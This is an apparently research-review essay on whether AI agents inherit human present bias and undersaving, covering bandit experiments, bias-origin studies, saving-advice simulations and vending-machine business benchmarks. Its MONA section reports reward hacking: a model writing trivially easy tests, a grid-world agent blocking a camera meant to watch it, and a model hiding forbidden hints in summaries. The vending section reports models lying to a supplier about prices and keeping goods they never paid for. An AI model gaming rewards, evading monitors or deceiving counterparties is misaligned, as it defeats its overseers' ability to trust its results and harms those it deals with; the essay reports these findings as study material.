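Rewarding the model for outcomes reduced both its greed (trying too few of the buttons) and its tendency to copy the button that appeared most often in the record, but eliminated neither. The share of buttons tried fell during the first 10,000 updates before it rose, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that training makes greed worse. When the record contained many more repetitions, the trained model still copied the frequent button too often.

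Changing the reward helped more. Giving models an extra point during training for each new button they tried raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Models trained instead to imitate the standard rule's choices performed almost as well as the rule. Schmied and colleagues also conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing what to do and doing it, but the 87% and 21% figures come from the largest model, which they did not train.

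Greed resembles present bias because the agent takes a decent reward now and gives up more later. But even a strongly present-biased agent would usually explore. Suppose a familiar button always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untried one gives either 0 every time or 0.9 every time, with equal chances. Trying the new button lowers the expected reward on that press by 0.05. It also gives the agent an even chance of gaining 0.4 on each of the 49 remaining presses, for an average later gain of 9.8. An agent with β = 0.5 values that gain at 4.9 and still tries the button. Only a β below about 0.005 would stop it. A model that doesn't try the button is more likely overlooking the value of finding out, which is closer to inattention.

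Greed could still help undersaving survive, because an agent that settles early on spending freely may never try keeping a reserve.

### Biases from pretraining and from fine-tuning

Bini and colleagues suspected that human feedback had made newer models' preferences more human-like. Researchers can test which stage of training a bias comes from by changing one stage and holding another fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They fine-tuned each model on each set three times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples.

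They scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases, including the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' tests, and compared the models' bias profiles. A score of 0 means no systematic bias, and 1 is the strongest bias in the expected direction. Profiles from different pretrained models were on average 12% further apart than profiles from the same one. The corresponding difference for instruction sets was only 4%. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other groups had fine-tuned, and they conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

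The comparison supports a ranking of the two influences, but the 12% difference is modest. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so the experiment cannot show that the text was responsible.

Of the 32 scores, the most relevant to saving is the one for hyperbolic discounting, defined in the tests as preferring smaller immediate rewards to larger delayed ones.

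| Pretrained model | Instruction set | Scores from three seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.01, −0.18, 0.00 | −0.06 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.00, −0.03, 0.26 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | −0.02, −0.03, 0.10 | 0.01 |

The averages are all close to zero, and in three of the four rows the seeds differ by more than 0.1. The models showed no clear bias towards immediate rewards that either stage could have caused. They were weak models, which answered about half the questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, so stronger models may well behave differently. A single fine-tuned model is a poor basis for conclusions about discounting, since T5 trained on Flan scored 0.26 with one seed and −0.03 with another.

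*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B through the later stages of training, measuring deep and shallow biases separately after each stage. Fine-tuning on example answers roughly doubled the total proportion of bias, to 35.8%. It rose to 46.2% after training on preferred answers and to 51.5% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Nearly all the increase was in shallow biases, while deep biases stayed close to their pretrained level.

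*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested whether misleading cues could change answers that models otherwise got right. In 12 of 13 comparisons, models were more susceptible to the cues after the final training stage than after preference training, by up to 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Tulu models, that stage was reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

Both studies are evidence against the idea that rewarding correct results removes biases in general, though neither measured patience. If a model's practice problems rarely contain misleading cues, following such cues rarely reduces its reward, just as overspending doesn't reduce its reward on tasks that never require a reserve.

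A model can become more biased without becoming more like a person, because it can acquire errors that people do not make. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) argues that post-training makes models resemble people less.

### A discount curve from arithmetic

A model trained only on equations can develop a human-like discount curve. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small model with 10 million parameters on a million equations, such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.8 would use this equation to value a payment of 1 after one period and 10 after two.

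The researchers trained models on two sets of problems. In the "ecological" set, probabilities and amounts appeared as often as they do in everyday life. The researchers estimated how often each probability occurs from English phrases about chance, and how often each amount occurs from payments out of British bank accounts, where small sums are far more common than large ones. In the "uniform" set, every number within the range was equally likely. They also trained models on both sets with the answers scrambled.

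They then gave each model the calculations behind choices that people had faced in earlier experiments, and ran a regression on the model's activations to predict what the people had chosen. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices between earlier and later payments each method explained.

| Basis of the prediction | 221 participants | 12,906 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological problems | 67.8% | 95.5% |
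| Uniform problems | 64.0% | 96.1% |
| Ecological problems, scrambled answers | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Uniform problems, scrambled answers | 59.8% | 81.1% |
| Same model, untrained | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Hyperbolic formula fitted to the choices | 53.4% | 36.1% |

The distribution of the training problems had little effect on these predictions. Using everyday numbers in the problems improved the predictions by 3.8 percentage points in the smaller experiment and worsened them by 0.6 points in the larger one. For choices between gambles, it improved them by 1.5 and 2.3 points. Training on correct answers had a larger effect, improving predictions by 4 to 15 points for choices over time.

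The distribution of training problems made more difference to how the model represented delay. Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's activations for discount factors, covering delays of 0 to 30 days, to a single scale. In the model trained on everyday numbers, distant delays lay closer together on this scale than near ones, and a hyperbola with k = 0.08 fitted the pattern best. Studies of people choosing between small sums typically find a k between 0.01 and 0.1. The researchers rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 1, so the shape of the curve is better evidence than the exact value of k. Models trained on the other sets of problems showed fewer of these human-like distortions.

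This fits Gabaix and Laibson's account, in which imprecise estimates produce a hyperbolic curve without any bias in preferences. The result also weakens the argument that agents without appetites will lack human-like discounting. But the arithmetic model never chose between payments. The predictions came from a regression that the researchers fitted to people's choices, and even the everyday numbers came from human language and spending.

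### Training a chosen preference into a model

A developer who knows how an agent should weigh its options can train the preference in directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for risk. They asked the model Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investments, and they described its choices with the formula

V = μ − ρR

where μ is an investment's expected return, R measures its risk, and a larger ρ means more aversion to risk. The model had to answer with a single token, A or B, so its internal scores gave the exact odds of each choice. Before training, those odds implied a ρ of about 0.009.

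The researchers picked two targets, a nearly neutral ρ of 0.0001 and a more cautious 0.0045. For each target, they trained the model so that its log odds of choosing A over B moved towards κ(V_A − V_B), where κ controls how sharply the odds respond to a difference in value. On pairs of investments not in the training set, the two trained models had ρ values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively.

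Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within their 95% confidence intervals, but this is inconsistent with their own standard errors, since the results are about four standard errors from the targets. The misses are small in practical terms, at 13% and 1%.

Training also made the model more consistent in treating identical investments alike, raising its score from 0.84 out of 1 to about 0.99 with both training targets. The odds of choosing one investment over another should also stay the same when a clearly worse third one is added. The score for this rose from 0.92 to 0.95 with the nearly neutral target and fell to 0.80 with the cautious one.

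Other training methods can also shift risk attitudes. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on lottery choices that a utility formula labelled as better or worse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains models towards a constitution, a written description of the character they should have. This shifted their risk attitudes far more than the simpler fine-tuning methods it was compared with.

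The same approach should work for choices over time. A developer could replace the investments with dated payments and train the model to weight them by δᵗ, with no present bias. But the developer could just as easily train in a present bias, such as a β of 0.6, so the result depends on the chosen target. Buchanan and Foster tested only single-token answers about investments. A model trained this way might choose well between two payments and still spend its token budget too early, much as Gemma2 calculated the right button and pressed another.

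### Shortening the optimization horizon

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) changed the horizon but kept the rewards the same. They wanted to stop reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, and an agent whose training ignores later rewards has no incentive to take the early steps.

In one experiment, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the second reward also influenced how the model wrote tests. It learned to write correct but trivially easy tests and earned high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With a one-step horizon, equivalent to a training discount factor of 0, each action received credit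 only for its own reward. The model then earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

An experiment in a simulated grid world comes closer to saving, because the agent has to give up some reward first. The agent gains 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes one box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole. Even if this takes ten extra steps, the agent loses 0.1 and gains 1. Agents with longer optimization horizons learned to block the camera, but those with a one-step horizon did not.

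Farquhar and colleagues wanted to discourage this particular investment, but a one-step horizon would also discourage useful ones, such as keeping a reserve.

An agent with a one-step horizon can still learn to plan if an overseer rewards each step for its expected usefulness. In MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the overseer judges how much an action improves the agent's prospects and adds that judgement to the immediate reward. In the grid world, agents with a one-step horizon completed the task as intended when the overseer's approval was accurate, but they needed longer horizons as the approval became noisier. An agent trained this way would save about as much as its overseer thought wise, so an overseer who neglected distant needs could teach it to undersave.

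Another experiment showed that approval has to come from judging an action, not from trying it out. A model summarized loan applications, leaving out each applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary whether to lend. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and ordinary training taught the model to hint at it through the tone of its summaries. Training with a one-step horizon prevented this, but the hints returned when the approval score came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task.

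These were small, artificial tests. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming experiment the researchers first told the model it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems.

### Discounting and longer runs

Experiments with the training discount factor also show that the horizon affects behavior. With *ProCredit*'s training method, raising the factor from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of tasks that agents completed by about 3 to 13 percentage points. Agents trained at 0.95 had runs 9% to 20% shorter than those of agents trained with GRPO, but at 1 the runs were about as long. An agent that undervalued later results would also stop sooner and achieve less.

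*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that discount factors below 1 lowered a small model's success rate in text-based games. Discounting did help in *GEM*'s number-guessing game, where a good guesser needs fewer turns. The effect depends on whether extra turns are useful. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, researchers have rarely explored values other than 1. These comparisons also measured success and length, not whether the agent kept anything in reserve.

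Developers can also lengthen the horizon by training on longer tasks, but this makes learning less stable. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Outcomes to Actions* that GRPO works well on short interactions but becomes unstable on long ones, with sudden collapses in reward. They attribute much of this instability to GRPO's baseline, which is the average result expected at the start of the task. GRPO compares every action with that baseline, even when the agent's prospects have since changed.

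Suppose an agent starts with a 50% chance of success and a lucky search raises it to 90%. Every later action then receives an average credit of 0.4, whether or not it helped. If the search had failed and left a 10% chance, every later action would have received an average credit of -0.4. These errors cancel out over many runs, but they add noise, which makes small biases harder to correct.

### Teaching people to look ahead

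Feedback can also make people less short-sighted. In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues asked volunteers to plan three-step routes. Each location held a gain or a loss, which participants could pay $1 per location to reveal before setting off. The gain or loss was at most $4 on the first step, $8 on the second and $48 on the third, so the best strategy was to inspect the possible final destinations first.

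Lieder and colleagues counted participants as present-biased if they looked only at the first step. Half the participants practised with a tutoring program. After each mistake, the program pointed out a better place to look and made them wait before continuing. The others practised alone. The table shows the strategies participants used in the first experiment.

| Strategy | With tutor, first trial | With tutor, after practice | Alone, first trial | Alone, after practice |
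|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked only at the first step | 45.1% | 0% | 37.7% | 9.4% |
| Did not look ahead at all | 29.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| Near-optimal planning | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 26.4% |

Rewarding people for the whole route removed most of this short-sightedness even without the tutor. The tutor's feedback on their planning removed the rest and almost doubled the number of people who found a near-optimal strategy. In later tests without feedback, tutored participants earned an average of $36.20 per trial, compared with $24.60 for the others.

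The second experiment tested whether the skill carried over to a different problem with five steps, and tutored participants again did better, at $37.40 against $27.40. In the third, the benefit reportedly lasted at least a day. Its printed averages, $39.90 and $39.10, are too close to be consistent with the strong statistical result printed beside them, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

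In the fourth experiment, everyone read an explanation of the best strategy. A day later, those who had only read it earned $24.20 per trial, while those who had also practised with the tutor earned $38.00. People often failed to do what they knew was best, and Gemma2 had the same problem with its buttons. Watching a video of the strategy worked as well as practice, and those who watched it earned $38.80 on average. Gemma2 also learned well by imitating good choices.

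The tutor changed where people looked. A participant who ignored a possible $48 in the third step may have cared about it as much as anyone but not thought to check for it, which is inattention more than present bias. The experiments therefore support the idea that training can correct poor foresight when distant outcomes are large and there is plenty of practice. They do not test whether training can change how much a person, or an AI agent, cares about a later reward they already know about.

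## Saving advice and agents that manage resources

Language models advise people on saving, and developers have put them in charge of simulated and real businesses. A model that had inherited human undersaving might advise people to save too little, or let a business run short of money. The most detailed study of saving advice found that models instead told people to save too much. Agents that run businesses do lose money, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with how they weigh the future.

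### A lifetime of following the advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write to a language model. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The researchers dropped messages that were too vague or looked AI-written, which left 952 people.

They then simulated 1,000 people who follow the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for life. Each starts at age 22 with no savings, retires at 65 and dies by 90, with incomes, job losses, taxes and investment returns modelled on American data. Every year, the researchers draw a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status and replace its figures with the simulated person's. They ask GPT-5.2, which has no memory of earlier years, for up to 200 words of advice. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the advice into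 dollar amounts to spend and save. The simulated person follows these exactly, and the simulation draws the next year's income and returns at random.

In one example, a 26-year-old with $62,223 in after-tax income and $24,380 in savings wants to go out more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2 recommends building an emergency fund, investing 15% to 25% of gross pay, and putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate "fun" account that the person must use. GPT-5 Mini converts this advice into a savings amount of $17,845, or 29% of after-tax income.

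That translation looks wrong. The total includes $5,400 in safe assets, exactly twelve times the midpoint of the monthly fun money. GPT-5 Mini seems to have treated the fun money as savings, although GPT-5.2 told the person to enjoy it. Without that $5,400, the saving rate would be 20%. Such errors could make the advice look thriftier than it is, but they probably do not explain the main results, because lifetime spending was very similar when GPT-5.2 gave the dollar amounts itself.

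People who followed the advice would be much better prepared than most people are. In every age group, more than 20% of the respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30, and they typically retired with over $1 million. The comparison overstates the benefit of the advice, because the simulated people always follow it and never have to buy a house or manage a debt.

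### A discount factor above one

Choukhmane and colleagues also worked out what preferences would justify the advice. They calculated the best choices for savers with different levels of patience and risk aversion, then looked for the saver who most closely matched the simulated people in wealth relative to income during working life and in the share of wealth held in stocks at all ages. The last column of the table applies each discount factor over 30 years.

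| Source of the advice | Annual discount factor | Weight on utility 30 years away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, respondents' prompts | 1.034 | 273% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, respondents' prompts | 1.054 | 484% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, respondents' prompts | 1.032 | 257% |
| GPT-5.2, structured prompt | 0.990 | 74% |

A discount factor above 1 gives later consumption more weight than present consumption. A saver with a factor of 1.034 would care almost three times as much about comfort at 60 as at 30. Standard theory has people weight the future no more than the present, so by that standard the advice leads to oversaving, which means keeping more in reserve than one's long-run objective calls for. The advice could still suit someone who wanted to leave money to their children, but few respondents mentioned this.

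The structured prompt contained the person's full circumstances, expected returns and tax rules. It also included instructions for GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning. The prompt lowered the discount factor by 0.044, twice the largest difference between any two of the three models on the respondents' own prompts.

### Savings that stay untouched

Even a very patient saver would draw on savings in an emergency. But when simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, GPT-5.2 had them cut their consumption by a similar percentage, although they had sizable savings they could easily have used. In the optimising model, consumption barely falls after a job loss.

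Extreme patience cannot explain this. The fitted saver has a risk aversion of 5.3, so marginal utility is proportional to 1/c^5.3, where c is consumption. Halving consumption therefore makes an extra dollar about 39 times as valuable (2^5.3), while the saver gives utility a year later only 3.4% more weight. A saver with these preferences would therefore spend the reserve.

The same problem appears in retirement. More than 98% of GPT-5.2's recommended withdrawals were 4% or less of the person's assets, in line with a rule of thumb that became popular after a 1998 study of retirement spending. Almost nobody in the fitted model withdraws so little, even with a discount factor of 1.034.

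Other recommendations also look like rules of thumb. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of the saving rates, and multiples of $5,000 made up 34% of the amounts. An optimiser's choices would vary smoothly with income and wealth. When GPT-5.2 received all the person's details and gave the figures directly, 18.7% of saving rates were still multiples of 10% and 92.4% of withdrawals were 4% or less.

GPT-5.2 also tended to give advice about new savings without mentioning existing ones. When a rise in the stock market increased the share of stocks in a person's portfolio, the model seldom suggested selling any, whereas real investors reverse about half of such shifts. Its advice after a job loss fits this pattern, since it adjusts spending to this year's income and largely ignores past savings. This resembles inattention, but because it neglects existing wealth, the person saves too much. Listing the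 person's savings in the prompt hardly changed this advice, but the full structured prompt made the fall in consumption smaller and shorter.

### Why the advice is so thrifty

The models may be repeating rules from financial writing, which would explain the round numbers, the 4% withdrawals, and the similar results from three models made by two companies. GPT-5.2 also brought up easily accessible savings in 84% of its answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned the subject. Writers of financial advice mostly address people who save too little, so they have more reason to warn against spending than against thrift. A model trained on human text could learn this advice without learning the undersaving it is meant to correct.

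Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that the models may set high targets because people tend to miss them. If a user will save only 70% of what an adviser recommends, the adviser should recommend saving about 21% of income to get them to save 15%. This could explain why the models recommend high saving rates during working life, but it explains less well why they tell an unemployed person with ample savings to halve their spending. A researcher could test the explanation by telling the model that an employer will deduct the money automatically. If the explanation is right, the model should then recommend a lower rate.

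The evidence best fits copied rules, perhaps with some deliberate caution. A settled disposition to favor the future is also possible, but it fits less well because the results changed with the prompt. One change of prompt brought GPT-5.2's discount factor below 1, and much smaller changes affected the saving rate. The rate was about 4 percentage points higher when a prompt mentioned wider economic conditions, such as inflation or a possible recession, and about 10 points lower when a prompt mentioned financial hardship. Even when an identical prompt was repeated five times, the recommendations for annual consumption typically had a standard deviation of $3,220.

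Training on human feedback could strengthen the tendency toward thrift. Raters see the advice but not its long-term results, so if they prefer answers that sound prudent, training will reward thrift even where it does harm. Choukhmane and colleagues did not compare models before and after this training, so their results cannot show whether it has this effect.

Advising other people to save is also different from saving for oneself. GPT-5.2 gives up nothing when it recommends a saving rate of 20%. The fitted discount factor therefore describes its advice and is weak evidence of how it would spend its own token budget.

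In some simulations, models make a household's decisions. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to run 100 households that decided each month whether to work and what share of their wealth to spend. *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added longer memories and an index of each household's economic confidence. Both papers evaluated their simulated households by whether they produced realistic inflation, unemployment and similar statistics. Real households often undersave, so a realistic simulation may contain undersaving too. *EconAI* also uses a formula that cuts spending when confidence is low, so some of its households' caution doesn't come from the model's own choices.

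### A vending machine for a year

When an agent runs a business, its spending affects how much money it has later. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock adds nothing to it.

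The best models make steady profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $5,422 for Claude Fable 5.1. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance.

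Earlier models often lost track of what was happening. *Vending-Bench* (2025), which introduced the original test, traces failed runs to misread delivery dates, forgotten orders and long digressions that the models rarely recovered from. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not get its products into the machine, emailed warnings that the business was about to collapse, and declared it closed. It then protested when the daily fees continued. The model stopped trading because it had misunderstood its situation, not because it had overspent and run out of money.

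Among newer models, the top scorers work steadily all year and buy at good prices, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Some also cheat. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. A high balance can therefore reflect cheating as well as good resource management.

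At least one recent model was too reluctant to spend. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth at running a simulated vending machine business for a year. It missed wholesale prices by placing small orders, and it bargained weakly. It also suspected that it was being tested and treated a supplier's closure as a trap. Small orders limit the possible loss when suppliers cheat or go out of business, as they can in the simulation, but Fable 5.2 seems to have taken this precaution too far.

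Keeping too much cash could also indicate impatience. A present-biased household overspends because consumption is its immediate reward. A business, however, gives up cash now to buy inventory and gets more cash later, so an agent that cares too much about today's balance will buy too little. Suppose $100 of inventory will bring in $150 next week. An agent that weights later payments by β = 0.6 values the $150 at $90 and keeps its cash, while one with β = 0.9 values it at $135 and buys. With returns this high, the test would reveal only a strong bias, and even then an observer could mistake the bias for caution.

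### Empty shelves and full warehouses

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 40,000 yuan and 20 simulated vending machines to run for 180 days. Orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and sending staff to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Stored goods incur rent and eventually expire. The final score counts cash plus unexpired stock at cost, so a model has no reason to empty its warehouse before the end.

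The researchers compared the models with a fixed rule that estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales. It builds on a standard formula for choosing how much stock to hold, in which the chance of meeting all demand should equal

s/(s + h)

where s is the profit lost for each unit the business is short, and h is the cost of each unit left over. If a missed sale loses 2 yuan and a leftover unit costs 0.5 yuan, the chance should be 0.8, so the business should hold enough to meet demand four times out of five. This is a form of precautionary saving, with goods in place of money.

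| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Average shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.60% |
| Fixed rule | 211 | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.60% |

Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other manager, but its machines were completely empty about a quarter of the time, even though it had suitable products in the warehouse. Like the savings of GPT-5.2's unemployed clients, this reserve did little good because the agent did not use it when needed.

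DeepSeek kept its machines full but spent too much on visits. In one run, it paid 35 yuan to send staff to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan of gross profit since the previous day's visit. Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. It already had 2,158 unsold units of one of those products when it ordered 80 more. Another time, it checked only the total number of units in the warehouse, and all 49 of its restocking requests failed because the products it requested had run out.

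Pricing mistakes mattered less. Shi and colleagues estimated how much more profit each model could have made by charging better prices for the stock in its machines. GPT-6.1 Sol missed out on about 30 yuan per machine per day, far more than any other model, but still finished well ahead.

In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. An agent that kept abandoning a good long-run plan might show this pattern, but so would one that let storage and visiting costs build up, as DeepSeek did. Demand and stock levels also changed during the runs, so the slowdown does not show that the agents' decisions got worse.

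### Real shops and short trials

Agents running real shops have often given money away. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money by selling goods below cost and offering discounts (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*). Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic found that unprofitable weeks largely disappeared in a second phase, which used newer models and software for keeping customer records.

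A similar experiment in a newspaper's offices went worse. According to Futurism, an agent with $1,000 ruined its business with purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

These agents overspent, and their behavior resembles present bias because the customer's approval is immediate and the loss comes later. But a model that has learned from human feedback to please whoever it is talking to could make the same mistakes without discounting the future. The losses also depended on customers who were trying to exploit the agent, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle a budget alone.

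A more recent trial favored agents that spent little. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business began with $1,000 and the trial lasted just over three days.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
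| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and came first without selling anything. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. Astra may not have been trying to save money, since Faisal reports that it also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which would have limited what it could buy.

Training on such short trials could teach an agent to hoard if its reward is the final bank balance, because it learns to avoid any investment that pays off after the trial ends. If the reward comes from consumption instead, the same short trials can cause undersaving, since the agent learns to spend everything before the end.

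### Paying to think

Agents also spend resources when they reason. In *Vending-Bench 2*, they pay $100 for every million tokens they write, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. An extra 100,000 tokens of planning cost $10, as much as five days' fees for the machine. The leaderboard gives only final balances, which do not show whether a model planned too little in order to save tokens or spent more on planning than it gained.

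Comparing running costs with earnings shows how much each model's reasoning is worth to its operator. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% of GPT-6 Astra's balance for about an eighth of the cost ($104 a run against $810). In *AutoVend*, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek (roughly $240 against $3), and its assets grew 2.9 times as much. DeepSeek earned far more per dollar of computing, but the additional $240 or so spent on GPT-6.1 Sol brought in about 175,000 yuan, so an agent that economised on computing here would have lost far more than it saved.

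These comparisons do not test whether an agent with a fixed token allowance would leave enough for later work. None of the business trials isolates time preference either, because each decision also depends on forecasts, prices, trust in suppliers and memory. A cleaner test could offer an agent the same goods from two equally reliable suppliers, one charging less but delivering later. Varying the delay would show how much the agent will pay to avoid waiting. Offering the choice a month in advance and again on the day would show whether the agent sticks to its plan.
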